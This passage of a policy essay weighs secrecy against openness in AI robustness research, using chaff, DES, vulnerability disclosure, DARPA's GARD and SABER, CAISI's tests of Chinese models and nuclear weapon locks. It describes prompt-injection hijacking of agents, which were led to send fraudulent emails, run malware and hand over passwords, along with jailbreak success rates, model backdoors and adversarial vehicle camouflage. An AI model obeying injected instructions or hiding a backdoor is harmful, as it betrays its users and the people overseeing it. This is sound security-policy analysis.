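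Radar finds an aircraft by sending out radio waves and detecting the echo. A metal strip half as long as the radar's wavelength resonates and sends back a strong echo, so a cloud of strips can hide an aircraft among thousands of false echoes. In early 1942 Joan Curran, a British radar researcher, worked out a practical way to drop packets of aluminium strips from aircraft. The British called the strips Window.

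The attack exploited the fact that all German radars worked in no more than three frequency ranges. The British had learned this through further reconnaissance after commandos brought back parts of a Würzburg radar in February 1942. But Frederick Lindemann, the government's leading scientific adviser, warned that the Luftwaffe would quickly copy the strips and use them in a new Blitz. The commands responsible for Britain's air defence blocked British use of them until July 1943.

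German researchers had tested the same idea in about 1942 under the name Düppel, and held back for the same reason. For over a year, each side knew how to blind the other's radar and kept quiet about it, without any agreement and without knowing how much the other knew. Secrecy evidently did little to stop other people from having the idea. Meanwhile, a Japanese naval officer invented a paper-backed version that his side used over the Solomon Islands in mid-1943.

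The RAF first used Window on a large scale in the raids on Hamburg in late July 1943. German searchlights wandered across the sky, guns fired at random, and false echoes filled the night fighters' displays. On the first night the British lost 12 of 791 bombers. The week of raids killed about 40,000 people.

The British dropped the strips once they had less to fear from a German copy, because by mid-1943 they expected their new short-wavelength radars to cope with foil. The Luftwaffe copied Window in October 1943. Its foil deceived Allied radars at Bari, in Italy, that December. It had less success with foil in raids on London in early 1944, when it had too few bombers to achieve much and British fighters often found them anyway.

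The Germans also adapted their defences. They sent fighters towards the densest clouds of foil, where pilots could look for bombers by the light of the fires below, and added equipment to their radars to reduce the effect of the strips. They took these measures after Hamburg, although German scientists had understood the attack for over a year. Secrecy may well have contributed to the delay, because engineers and pilots can't prepare for an attack they don't know about.

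A state that finds a way to fool drones would face a similar choice. It would need to warn its own engineers without alerting the enemy, and the more systems it had to protect, the more people it would have to tell. AI makes one part of this easier than it was in 1943, because engineers can often train a model on a new attack without telling the soldiers who use it why it was updated, whereas German pilots had to learn new tactics.

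The case of Window supports the premise that militaries would keep robustness knowledge secret, but Window was a way of attacking radar, and neither side was protecting a general method for making radar robust. The history of encryption is closer to a case of protecting such a method.

### A public cipher with secret reasons

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. Anyone could read exactly how DES worked, but IBM did not explain some of the design choices.

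Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained why IBM had kept the reasoning behind the cipher's design secret. He had helped design the cipher, and his team had known since 1974 about a powerful attack called *differential cryptanalysis*. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), which advised IBM, the team decided that explaining the design would reveal the attack and weaken America's "competitive advantage" in cryptography.

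To see how the attack works, suppose that the attacker gets the cipher to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes bits of the secret key into a message with an operation called XOR, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If $a$ and $b$ are bits from the two messages and $k$ is a bit of the key, then

$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b$$

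The key cancels out, so the attacker can follow the *difference* between the messages without knowing the key, until that difference reaches one of the cipher's eight lookup tables. The tables change the difference in a way that depends on the messages and the key, so the attacker can only guess the result. DES repeats the process for 16 rounds. If the attacker guesses the whole path of differences correctly, they can work out parts of the key from the encrypted messages.

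The designers chose the tables to make every such path unlikely. They allowed no table to turn a given input difference into the same output difference for more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs, and they wired the tables together so that a difference would have to pass through many of them. The best remaining path passes through three tables every second round and succeeds there with probability 35/8192, or about 1 in 234. Because an attacker can bypass some rounds at the beginning and end, the path needs to hold for only twelve rounds and so has to get through the three tables six times:

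$$\left(\frac{35}{8192}\right)^6 \approx \frac{1}{1.6 \times 10^{14}}$$

The attacker would need roughly 160 trillion messages of their own choosing, all encrypted on a machine that held the secret key. Coppersmith reasonably considered that infeasible.

Researchers outside IBM and the NSA rediscovered the attack in stages. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir then developed it in a series of papers and applied it to the full DES. Their *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* notes that the IBM team had to keep its knowledge secret for 18 years.

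DES shows that a state can give away a defence while hiding the attack that inspired it. Banks got a stronger cipher, and for well over a decade the NSA could presumably use differential cryptanalysis against ciphers whose designers hadn't heard of it. A might similarly help B harden its AI systems by advising B never to let a single sensor trigger a nuclear alert, without revealing which of B's sensors A knows how to fool.

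But B would wonder why A was helping. Many people suspected that IBM was keeping quiet about the design of DES to hide a trap door, and Coppersmith wrote partly to dispel that suspicion. A Chinese ministry that received a hardened model from Washington would have more reason to worry, because a model can pass every acceptance test and still contain a backdoor. The ministry would probably prefer advice it could follow with its own engineers and data.

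Studying a defence can also reveal some of the reasons behind it. Outside researchers worked out several of IBM's design rules by studying the tables. An AI model is far harder to read than a table of numbers, but the attacks on the hardened KataGo showed that an opponent who can practise against a model doesn't need to understand it to beat it.

### What the US government does with software flaws

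The US government must regularly decide whether to share knowledge useful for both attack and defence. The NSA looks for *zero-day vulnerabilities*, software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. It can use such a flaw to spy on foreign governments, or tell the maker, whose fix will protect Americans and everyone else who uses the software. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) recounts that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to disclose them.

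Officials from several agencies weigh these choices in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the first Trump administration published in November 2017. Sauter (2017), in *Document*, reproduces the White House statement, which names four groups of interests:

- defence, such as how widely people use the software and how much harm an attacker could do
- intelligence, law enforcement and military operations
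- commercial interests, including the government's relations with technology companies
- relations with other countries

Disclosing a software flaw can mean losing the ability to exploit it. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes one remark: "We have given up some really exquisite capabilities". But secrecy can fail badly. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the policy's charter appeared amid growing concern over classified hacking tools that the government had lost and attackers had since used around the world. The best-known result was WannaCry, a May 2017 attack that used a stolen NSA method of breaking into Windows and disrupted British hospitals.

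The basic trade-off fits in a line. Let $E$ be what a secret flaw is worth to A for spying or attack, $D$ the damage to A if someone else exploits the flaw, and $\rho$ the chance that someone else finds or steals it. If disclosure leads to a complete repair, A should disclose when

$$\rho D > E$$

Suppose $E$ is 5. If the flaw is in an operating system that runs American hospitals and banks, $D$ might be 100, and A should disclose if $\rho$ is above 5%. A should keep the flaw secret if it is in a radio that only the Chinese navy uses, because $D$ is then close to zero. A government therefore has more reason to disclose flaws in software that both sides depend on, even if its rival also benefits from the repair.

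AI is probably raising $\rho$. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that language models are now as good as almost any security researcher at finding flaws, and that attackers and defenders can both run them. He thinks confidentiality protects much less than it did, because attackers no longer need to read about a flaw to learn of it, and that the hard part is now deciding which of the many reported flaws are real. Healey and Daniel also think the US process needs to change because of the number of flaws AI is finding.

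Military AI differs from ordinary software in two ways that make disclosure less attractive. The first is that a complete repair may not exist. Suppose a repair removes only a fraction $\phi$ of the possible damage, and disclosure lets everyone exploit the rest. A should then disclose only if

$$\rho > \frac{E}{D} + (1 - \phi)$$

With $E = 5$ and $D = 100$, the threshold is 5% if the repair is complete but 45% if it removes only 60% of the damage. Telling the model's maker in confidence would reduce this problem, since attackers would have to discover the remaining weakness themselves.

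The other difference is that A can often repair its own AI without repairing B's. A government can't easily fix Windows only on its own computers, because it depends on Microsoft, which sends the repair to customers everywhere. But if American engineers find that a pattern fools both sides' drones, they can train the American model on it and tell nobody. The Pentagon has more reason to disclose flaws in the commercial models it buys, since the company that makes a model may be the only one able to retrain it, and its other customers will then get the improvement too.

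### What closed testing can miss

Besides limiting what a rival learns, secrecy may make A's own systems worse. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if it falls into enemy hands. Cryptographers now state *Kerckhoffs's principle* as the rule that a cipher should be secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A soldier can change a captured key in minutes, but a new cipher may take years to design. If a design doesn't need to be secret, its owner can publish it and let outsiders look for faults.

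Outsiders have long found flaws in machine-learning defences. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and broke six completely and a seventh in part. The broken defences made it difficult to use standard attacks to find changes to an image that would raise the model's loss, but images that could fool the model still existed. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that survived. The inventors of the broken defences had tested them themselves, as a closed military laboratory would, and had thought they worked. The same was true of the language-model defences broken in 2025.

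Kerckhoffs's principle fits AI less neatly than it fits ciphers, because a model has no real equivalent of a key. Its parameters come closest, but hiding them may not help much. In the RAND tests, the attacker who had to guess did nearly as well as the one who knew everything, which strengthens the case against relying on secrecy. The lack of a key also means that an army can't publish a model, let outsiders attack it and then restore its security by changing a few secret numbers.

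The main reply to the case for open scrutiny is that a large state can attack its own systems in secret. DES supports this reply fairly well. A small team with help from the NSA found differential cryptanalysis at least 14 years before it began to appear in the open literature, and built a cipher that withstood it. But the team didn't anticipate *linear cryptanalysis*, which Mitsuru Matsui, an outsider, developed in the early 1990s. It needs about a tenth as much text as differential cryptanalysis and doesn't require the attacker to choose the messages. Coppersmith admitted that a stricter rule for the tables would have resisted it better. He also judged that the new attack was still harder in practice than trying every key, so the closed process hadn't failed by much.

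How well closed testing works depends partly on how many different people do it. Suppose any one team has a 10% chance of finding a particular weakness in A's system. If A has five teams and B has twenty, A will miss it with probability $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$, while B will find it with probability $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$. The chance that B knows of the weakness and A doesn't is then about 52%. If fifty outside teams also looked and told A what they found, A's chance of missing the weakness would fall to about 0.3%. B might hear about it too, so this helps A only if A can repair the fault or keep the system out of combat until it is repaired.

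AI agents strengthen the reply, because a government can now run thousands of automated testers without telling outsiders. The swarm that attacked Gemini 4 Argon is an early example. But copies of one model probably miss many of the same flaws. The calculations above assume that testers are independent, so they would greatly overstate how thorough such a swarm is.

Secrecy also separates people who should be sharing what they know. Green and Long describe how the Pentagon restricts its most sensitive programmes to short lists of people, so that very few officials can see all of them. An office that knows how to fool a certain kind of image classifier may therefore have no contact with the engineers fitting the same kind to American drones. In classified war games, players may learn only that a secret capability exists and will work, which one American war gamer called "magic pixie dust".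 Holmes adds that a weapon nobody can practise with under realistic conditions tends to disappoint in battle.

A military can let outsiders attack a general defense method on harmless public models, then apply the method to its own systems and keep the test results secret. The outside attacks would expose flaws in the method itself, which the published record suggests inventors are most likely to fool themselves about. Closed testing would still have to find any mistakes in how the military had applied the method to its drones.

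## How open robustness research is in practice

Chinese and American researchers publish a great deal about how to fool AI models and how to defend them, so rivals don't hide everything they know about robustness. The reasons for secrecy apply mostly to attacks on particular systems and to the test results of a military's own weapons, and much less to general methods. We would therefore expect general methods to be published more often than those attacks and test results. The available evidence fits that prediction fairly well, although the evidence that would test it best is secret.

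### Who publishes

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, counts scientific articles by topic and country. The table combines figures from its *Adversarial machine learning*, which covers research on attacking and defending models, and its *AI safety*. An article counts for a country if at least one author works there.

| English-language articles, 2019–2024 | China | United States |
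|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 8,984 (27% of world total) | 6,064 (18%) |
| Growth over the period | +105% | −9% |
| Share of the most-cited articles | 32% | 26% |
| AI safety | 6,772 (12%) | 11,829 (21%) |
| Growth over the period | +365% | +66% |
| Share of the most-cited articles | 16% | 30% |

The United States leads in AI safety as a whole, but China leads in adversarial machine learning. Nine of the ten organisations with the most articles on adversarial machine learning are Chinese, and the tenth is in Singapore. But American articles average 43.3 citations each, compared with 25.9 for Chinese ones. Companies also publish, including Microsoft with 140 articles, Tencent with 128, Alibaba with 125 and IBM with 120.

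Chinese researchers publish more about robustness than about AI safety in general, even though robustness is the area of safety where the military motive for secrecy is clearest. One explanation is that attacks on image classifiers make good academic projects, because they need little computing power, the benchmarks are public, and a successful attack is easy to demonstrate. These projects suit doctoral students who need to publish and are not thinking about relative gains between militaries.

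The counts are rough. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that a machine-learning model picks out the AI safety articles using a very broad definition, and that the model makes mistakes. The figures for adversarial machine learning may be inflated by work on generative adversarial networks, an image-generation method that has little to do with this subject despite the similar name. ETO also leaves out all non-public research and articles published only in Chinese. Excluding the Chinese articles probably understates China's lead.

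### Joint work

Co-authors share work that their readers never see, such as failed experiments and unfinished code, so joint papers are better evidence of openness than papers that each country's researchers publish separately.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that US and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American researchers and has stayed ahead since, but most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. The figures exclude 2023 and 2024, for which data were incomplete, so they don't cover the period since the latest restrictions.

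Their figures cover AI safety as a whole, and robustness might differ. ETO's table doesn't settle this because it counts a joint article once for each country and doesn't show how many articles are joint.

More recent figures cover NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Ben's Bites' *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* summarises a WIRED study, which found that 141 of the papers (2.7%) involved collaboration between US and Chinese laboratories, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) in 2024. The fall in share is too small to show that researchers are moving away from collaboration, and the figures cover all AI topics, not just robustness.

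Some joint work has involved people close to the Chinese military. A US House committee examined joint publications that the Pentagon had helped fund. More than 700 of them, just over half, had links to Chinese defence research and industrial organisations, according to The Tribune's *Pentagon tightens research security after probe flags China-linked collaborations*. These papers come from many fields, and most probably have nothing to do with robustness, but they show that until recently the Pentagon wasn't keeping its basic research away from Chinese defence scientists.

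### Camouflage for cars

Two of the ten most prolific organisations in ETO's table have long-standing defence ties. Xidian University, with 227 articles, grew out of a radio school that the Red Army founded in 1931. The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, with 219, has been under US export restrictions since 2012.

Chinese defence institutions have also published attacks relevant to military vehicles. In *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021), researchers at Beihang University, one of China's main defence universities, designed paint patterns that draw a model's attention away from a vehicle. They also tried to make the patterns look like ordinary decoration so that people wouldn't be suspicious.

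Researchers at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research institute, co-wrote *FCA* (2022). Many earlier attacks put a patch on one part of a car, but the patch stopped working when the camera moved or something blocked the view. *FCA* instead adjusts the pattern on the car's entire painted surface, using a simulator to view it from many angles and distances, so that detection software fails on as many views as possible.

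Both teams attacked publicly available models and tested their patterns in simulation and on model cars. The RAND researchers who drove a Jeep under a real drone found that patterns like these often fail outdoors, so neither paper shows an enemy how to hide a convoy. But the PLA's scientists evidently felt free to publish the general method, and an American engineer who wants to train a drone against full-body camouflage can start with their paper.

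The PLA may have lost little by publishing if another team was about to have the same idea. It could still keep secret anything it learned by testing patterns on full-size vehicles against copies of American sensors. Outsiders can't tell from its publications whether it has run such tests.

### An open programme and a closed one

DARPA has run one programme on each side of the line. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), was about defences. DARPA (2021) announced that it was releasing GARD's tools to "jump-start" the research community and encourage stronger defences. As DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception* describes them, they include:

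- Armory, a platform for testing defences repeatedly under the same conditions
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a collection of software for attacking and defending models
- APRICOT, a set of data for research on adversarial patches

IBM, Google Research, MITRE, the University of Chicago and the contractor Two Six Technologies produced the material for DARPA's programme, and anyone can use it, including the PLA. According to FedScoop, Bruce Draper, who managed the programme, said that in cryptography "letting people take a run at things" had led to better technology. FedScoop also reported that the tools were meant to help keep foreign powers away from data and code that might be used in weapons. DARPA seems to have judged that American defences would gain more from outside scrutiny than Chinese defences would from free software.

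The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), attacks existing military systems. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, thinks laboratory demonstrations are a poor guide to the battlefield. In most of them, DARPA explains, researchers control the data and can see inside the model. In his slides for potential contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) said the Pentagon didn't know the risks of the AI-enabled systems it was using because nobody tested them under realistic attack.

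SABER's plan was to build a *red team*, a group that plays the enemy, with skills in physical disguise, adversarial AI, hacking and electronic warfare. Over two years the team would attack an autonomous ground vehicle and then a small autonomous drone. Each exercise would last nine months, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. Bastian's slides mark eight places where an attacker could interfere, from the scene in front of the sensors to the database of training examples and the finished model.

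The programme scores the red team with a formula:

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

$P$ is how well the system performs under attack, as a fraction of how well it performs normally. $T$ and $C$ are the time and money the attack takes, each scaled to a standard range, and the weights $\theta$ add up to one. A higher $R$ means a more effective red team, and DARPA aimed to raise $R$ by 40% during each exercise.

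Suppose the weights are equal, $T$ and $C$ are both 0.5, and the red team slows the vehicle to 80% of its normal speed. $R$ is then 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If time and cost stayed the same, the team would have to slow the vehicle to 29% of its normal speed to meet the goal. If it instead carried out the original attack in half the time and at half the cost, $R$ would rise by 38%, almost enough to meet the goal. The formula therefore gives higher scores to cheap attacks that a team can prepare quickly, which suits a contest in which each side keeps replacing its models.

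Although all of this is public, the red team's findings are not. SABER is a Secret programme, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Participants in the exercises need a security clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication in advance because it doesn't class the work as fundamental research. Universities can include foreign students who are permanent US residents but must keep them away from the classified parts. Contractors can do a fair amount of the work in unclassified settings between exercises, so some general techniques may still become public.

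SABER is meant to assess vulnerabilities, not to make systems more robust, despite its name. DARPA told contractors that it wasn't interested in defence, although the red team would pass its findings to the people who run the systems. When a contractor asked whether ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones were within scope, DARPA replied that they "certainly" were. So the same team may learn how American drones fail and how to make Chinese ones fail. SABER is the strongest public evidence for the prediction of secrecy, because DARPA stopped doing the work openly at about the point where it began to involve real weapons.

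GARD's openness also helped SABER, the closed programme. Bastian told contractors that no adequate tools existed for attacking AI in the field, and his slide on the gap links to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. SABER's contractors could start with public software and add what was missing without publishing it, and a Chinese programme could do the same.

### What the rules restrict

US arms-export rules cover some robustness knowledge without mentioning AI. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations control equipment specially designed to feed false signals to radars and missile seekers, "electronic counter-countermeasure" equipment that resists such signals, and the technical data for both. An American contractor would need a licence to email a Chinese colleague the design of a seeker that can tell targets from decoys, and the State Department wouldn't grant one.

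The same rules exempt information that is already public, and most university research whose results the researchers are free to publish. The exemption for research ends if the researchers accept limits on publication, or if the government pays for the work and restricts who may see it. A paper on adversarial training is therefore unrestricted, but the results of a SABER exercise are restricted. The law was written with radar in mind, but it separates general methods from the details of particular weapons, roughly as one would expect from the argument about secrecy.

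In 2020, China added "information defence technology" and "information countermeasures technology" to its catalogue of technologies that require an export licence. The entries describe ordinary computer security, such as finding software flaws and planting malicious code, and don't mention adversarial machine learning. An official could perhaps read these entries broadly enough to cover a method for poisoning a rival's training data. But the rules apply to transfers through trade, investment and technical cooperation, and Chinese universities publish adversarial attacks every week.

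Recent American measures deal with who works together and not with what they may publish:

- The Pentagon keeps a list of foreign institutions that it considers a threat to the research it funds. The 2025 version names 130 organisations in China, Russia and Iran. From fiscal 2026 the Pentagon may not fund fundamental research that involves a partnership with any of them, including shared use of equipment, and in August 2026 it was auditing foreign ties at 30 American institutions, as Military Times' *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions* (2026) reports.
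- In December 2025 the Pentagon ordered damage assessments of selected collaborations that the House committee had identified, according to The Tribune.
- By April 2026 its policy for fundamental research awards barred collaboration with any entity on a US government restricted list, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition* (2026).

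Congress did not adopt the strictest proposals. The defence act for fiscal 2026 left out a Senate provision that would have barred universities with Pentagon research money from contracts with certain foreign entities. According to the American Institute of Physics, it also left out a House provision aimed at lead researchers and kept the Pentagon's power to grant waivers case by case. The final act also omitted the SAFE Research Act, which the Association of American Universities had opposed. In its 2026 guidance, the Department of War told reviewers that co-authorship is not "sufficient cause" by itself to reject a proposal.

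Sanctions can also limit who publishes at conferences. In March 2026 NeurIPS announced that it would stop accepting papers from organisations under US sanctions, which effectively excluded Huawei. China's largest federation of scientists and engineers responded with a boycott, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. NeurIPS apologised and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, applies only to people and organisations on one sanctions list, and to their affiliates.

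These measures will probably reduce joint work on robustness, but they don't make the research secret. A professor at Carnegie Mellon who drops a Chinese co-author to keep a Pentagon grant can still post the paper online, where the former co-author can read it the same day. A fall in joint papers would therefore be weak evidence that either side had started hiding its methods.

### When a government publishes its rival's weaknesses

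The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, has published weaknesses it found in Chinese AI, even though the United States might have reason to keep them secret if it gains from that brittleness.

CAISI's first report on a Chinese developer, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the tests measured *agent hijacking*, the use of prompt injection to divert an agent from its user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the injected instructions as those built on leading American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and handed over passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same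 DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

The jailbreak figures are easier to interpret than the hijacking ratio. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 60% against 5%, which would make the DeepSeek model unusable for sensitive work, or 6% against 0.5%, which some users might accept.

CAISI later tested four more Chinese models. Its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking covers capability, censorship and how many people use the model. CAISI (2026) measured DeepSeek V4 Pro's capability and cost, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking ability and safeguards against misuse. None of these reports gives results on hijacking.

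The exception is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which evaluates what was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released in June. CAISI placed agents in a simulated office and planted attacks in their emails, calendars and documents. It tried 31 public attacks, using a separate set of practice cases to choose the best one for each model and situation. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to devise new attacks tailored to each model, one candidate at a time, in five independent runs. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

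The second test is more informative because a serious opponent won't stop at attacks from the internet, but it is also narrower, with only one malicious task and one place to hide the instructions. The comparison also covers filters as well as models. CAISI ran the American models with their makers' protective filters on and the Chinese ones without added filters, since a company that downloads an open-weight model gets no filters with it. That is fair to a customer choosing between products, but it overstates how far ahead American training methods are. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Gemini's filters and still found a wide gap.

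Officials were open that they published these results partly to discourage reliance on foreign AI. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. A warning that the models were easy to hijack might persuade companies to buy American ones, and would protect American users who might otherwise have trusted DeepSeek with their email.

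CAISI also gave up very little. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the PLA or any criminal can study them at leisure, and most of the public attacks in CAISI's tests would have been easy for DeepSeek to find. The hijacking test for GLM-5.2 is private. A score tells a developer that it has a problem, but not which hidden sentence caused the failure. Let $M$ be what A gains by warning customers, $E$ what the weakness is worth to A for spying or attack, and $f$ the chance that publication leads the rival to fix it when it otherwise wouldn't have. Publishing pays if

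$$M > fE$$

If $E$ is 5 and $f$ is 0.1, any commercial or protective benefit above 0.5 justifies publication. If the publication includes the exact attacks, $f$ might be 0.8, and the benefit would have to exceed 4. A government in this position should publish the scores and withhold the attacks, which is close to what CAISI did.

The reports may still have helped Chinese developers. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models, and its developer, Z.ai, had nine months to read the DeepSeek report. But Z.ai is a different company with its own reasons to improve, and nothing shows that the report influenced it. If publication embarrasses Chinese companies into fixing their models, the US government will have made its rival's AI more robust while trying to compete with it. That would benefit Americans who use those models, but might not benefit American intelligence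 agencies.

CAISI's reports concern commercial models that Americans also use, and American policymakers treat the reports as a tool of commercial competition, so the state isn't really giving up a military advantage by publishing them. A former official or analyst writing in Just Security in August 2026 cited all five reports in arguing for measures to "degrade" China's AI developers. CAISI has also published weaknesses in American AI. In an earlier study of how to test for hijacking, it attacked agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

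The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, tests Chinese models for safety and security with the help of the companies that make them. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models from three companies, but, by contrast with more open practice elsewhere, it has anonymised most of its results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Readers therefore learn that some Chinese models carry high risks, but not which ones. The motive may be as much to keep companies willing to take part as to deny information to foreigners, but foreigners don't get the information either way.

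### What the counts leave out

The open literature can't refute the prediction of secrecy, because it would look much the same whether or not secret work existed. Suppose the PLA has a large classified programme to fool American drones. Chinese universities would still publish thousands of articles on adversarial attacks, since their students need degrees and the methods apply to face recognition and self-driving cars. If a count of 8,984 articles is about equally likely with or without the programme, it is little evidence of whether the programme exists.

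Secrecy sometimes leaves a visible gap in published research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that the United States was working on a bomb. The 9% fall in American articles on adversarial machine learning more likely reflects researchers moving to language models, where ETO may file their work under AI safety, than secrecy. Germany's output fell by 13%, and few people suspect a secret German programme. It would be a better sign of secrecy if researchers who had been publishing on physical disguises for vehicles suddenly stopped, especially if they had just taken jobs at defence laboratories.

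SABER is direct evidence that the United States keeps some of its robustness research secret. The evidence for China is thinner and consists mainly of the PLA's articles and exercises on deceiving enemy AI. Neither shows how much each side has learned in secret. That knowledge could be only a list of settings for particular drones, or it could be years ahead of public research, as IBM and the NSA were during the fourteen years they kept differential cryptanalysis to themselves.

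Because general methods are already public, there is also a limit to what an agreement to share them could achieve. Chinese engineers can already download GARD's tools, and American engineers can already read the PLA's paper on camouflage. A government that offered only what was in the open literature would give its rival almost nothing new. To be worth negotiating over, an exchange would have to include something that isn't yet public, such as the results of tests on real systems, which both sides have the most reason to keep secret.

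## Whether accident prevention is really different

Accident prevention is supposed to be easier to share than robustness, because a weapon that one rival fires by mistake may hit the other. People who want rivals to cooperate on AI safety often point to the coded locks on nuclear weapons, which American officials described publicly, for Moscow's benefit, during one of the most dangerous years of the Cold War. But the United States later refused to share better locks with China and Pakistan, partly for the same reasons that militaries keep their work on robustness secret.

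### Locks on nuclear weapons

A *permissive action link* is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that stops the people who hold the weapon from setting it off without a code from higher up. American engineers developed the first ones around 1960, when many US weapons were kept at allied bases in Europe, some guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. They protect mainly against unauthorised use by a rogue officer, an ally or a thief. Such use belongs with accidents here because no rival government intends it.

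Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, asked in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) when a state will give this kind of technology to a rival. He compared four cases:

| Years | Other country | Technology | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–63 | Soviet Union | Basic | Shared it |
| 1990–99 | China | Complex | Withheld it |
| 1994–2007 | Russia | Complex | Shared it |
| 1998–2003 | Pakistan | Complex | Withheld it |

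In the early 1960s the United States disclosed little more than the idea of putting combination locks on nuclear bombs. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962, hoping that the Soviets would want them too. The early locks were fairly simple electromechanical devices, so a Soviet engineer who heard about them could work out the rest without seeing one.

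Later locks were much harder to explain. Some could disable the weapon after too many wrong codes, and designers buried the locks deep inside the weapon so that a thief couldn't wire around them. Ding argues that sharing such a lock takes *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people pick up by working together and can't fully write down. The lock is built into the warhead, so engineers can't discuss one for long without discussing the other. An American who helped a Chinese laboratory fit a complex lock might reveal how American warheads work, and would probably learn something about Chinese ones.

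Both sides would therefore have to trust the scientists involved. American and Russian weapons scientists began to build that trust by visiting each other's laboratories after the Soviet Union collapsed, and an agreement of December 1994 let them exchange technical information on warhead safety and security. American exchanges with Chinese weapons laboratories were more limited, and ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing warhead designs.

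David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in 2007 that some American officials feared the locks would teach Pakistan too much about US weapons. The same fear had stopped the Clinton administration from sharing the locks with China. The Pakistanis suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons, the nuclear version of a backdoor. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that American policymakers worried that if Pakistan felt more in control of its weapons, it might keep them closer to launch, which might raise the overall risk.

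Four cases can't establish much, and politics explains three of them nearly as well as Ding's theory does. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and on fairly good terms with Washington. The refusals to China began soon after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state, so any help with its warheads was legally awkward. Ties between scientists may have followed from good relations between governments. The Soviet case is better evidence for Ding, because McNaughton described the basic lock in a speech two months after the Cuban missile crisis, when relations were very bad, and the description exposed almost nothing else.

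If personal ties matter, the state of US–China contacts is discouraging. The two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

### An AI equivalent

Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has called for an AI equivalent of the locks, and the US National Security Commission on AI made a similar case in 2021. The closest equivalent would be a code that a commander must enter before a drone can fire. A government could describe this to a rival in a paragraph, as McNaughton did. But many AI accidents would happen after a commander had authorised the mission, for example when the software mistook an ambulance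 for a missile launcher.

Nuclear planners want a weapon that always works when the president orders it and never works otherwise. A lock helps prevent unauthorised use, but it doesn't make an authorised launch more likely to work, and a lost code could even stop one. Fitting locks therefore didn't make the Soviet Union more formidable in war. A weapon that confuses ambulances with launchers fails in both ways, because it fires at things it shouldn't and probably misses things it should hit. Fixing that confusion makes the weapon safer for bystanders but also more dangerous to the enemy.

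So the locks were an unusually easy case for rivals to cooperate on, but the United States still withheld the advanced versions from two of the three countries Ding studied.

### Accidents that a rival doesn't mind

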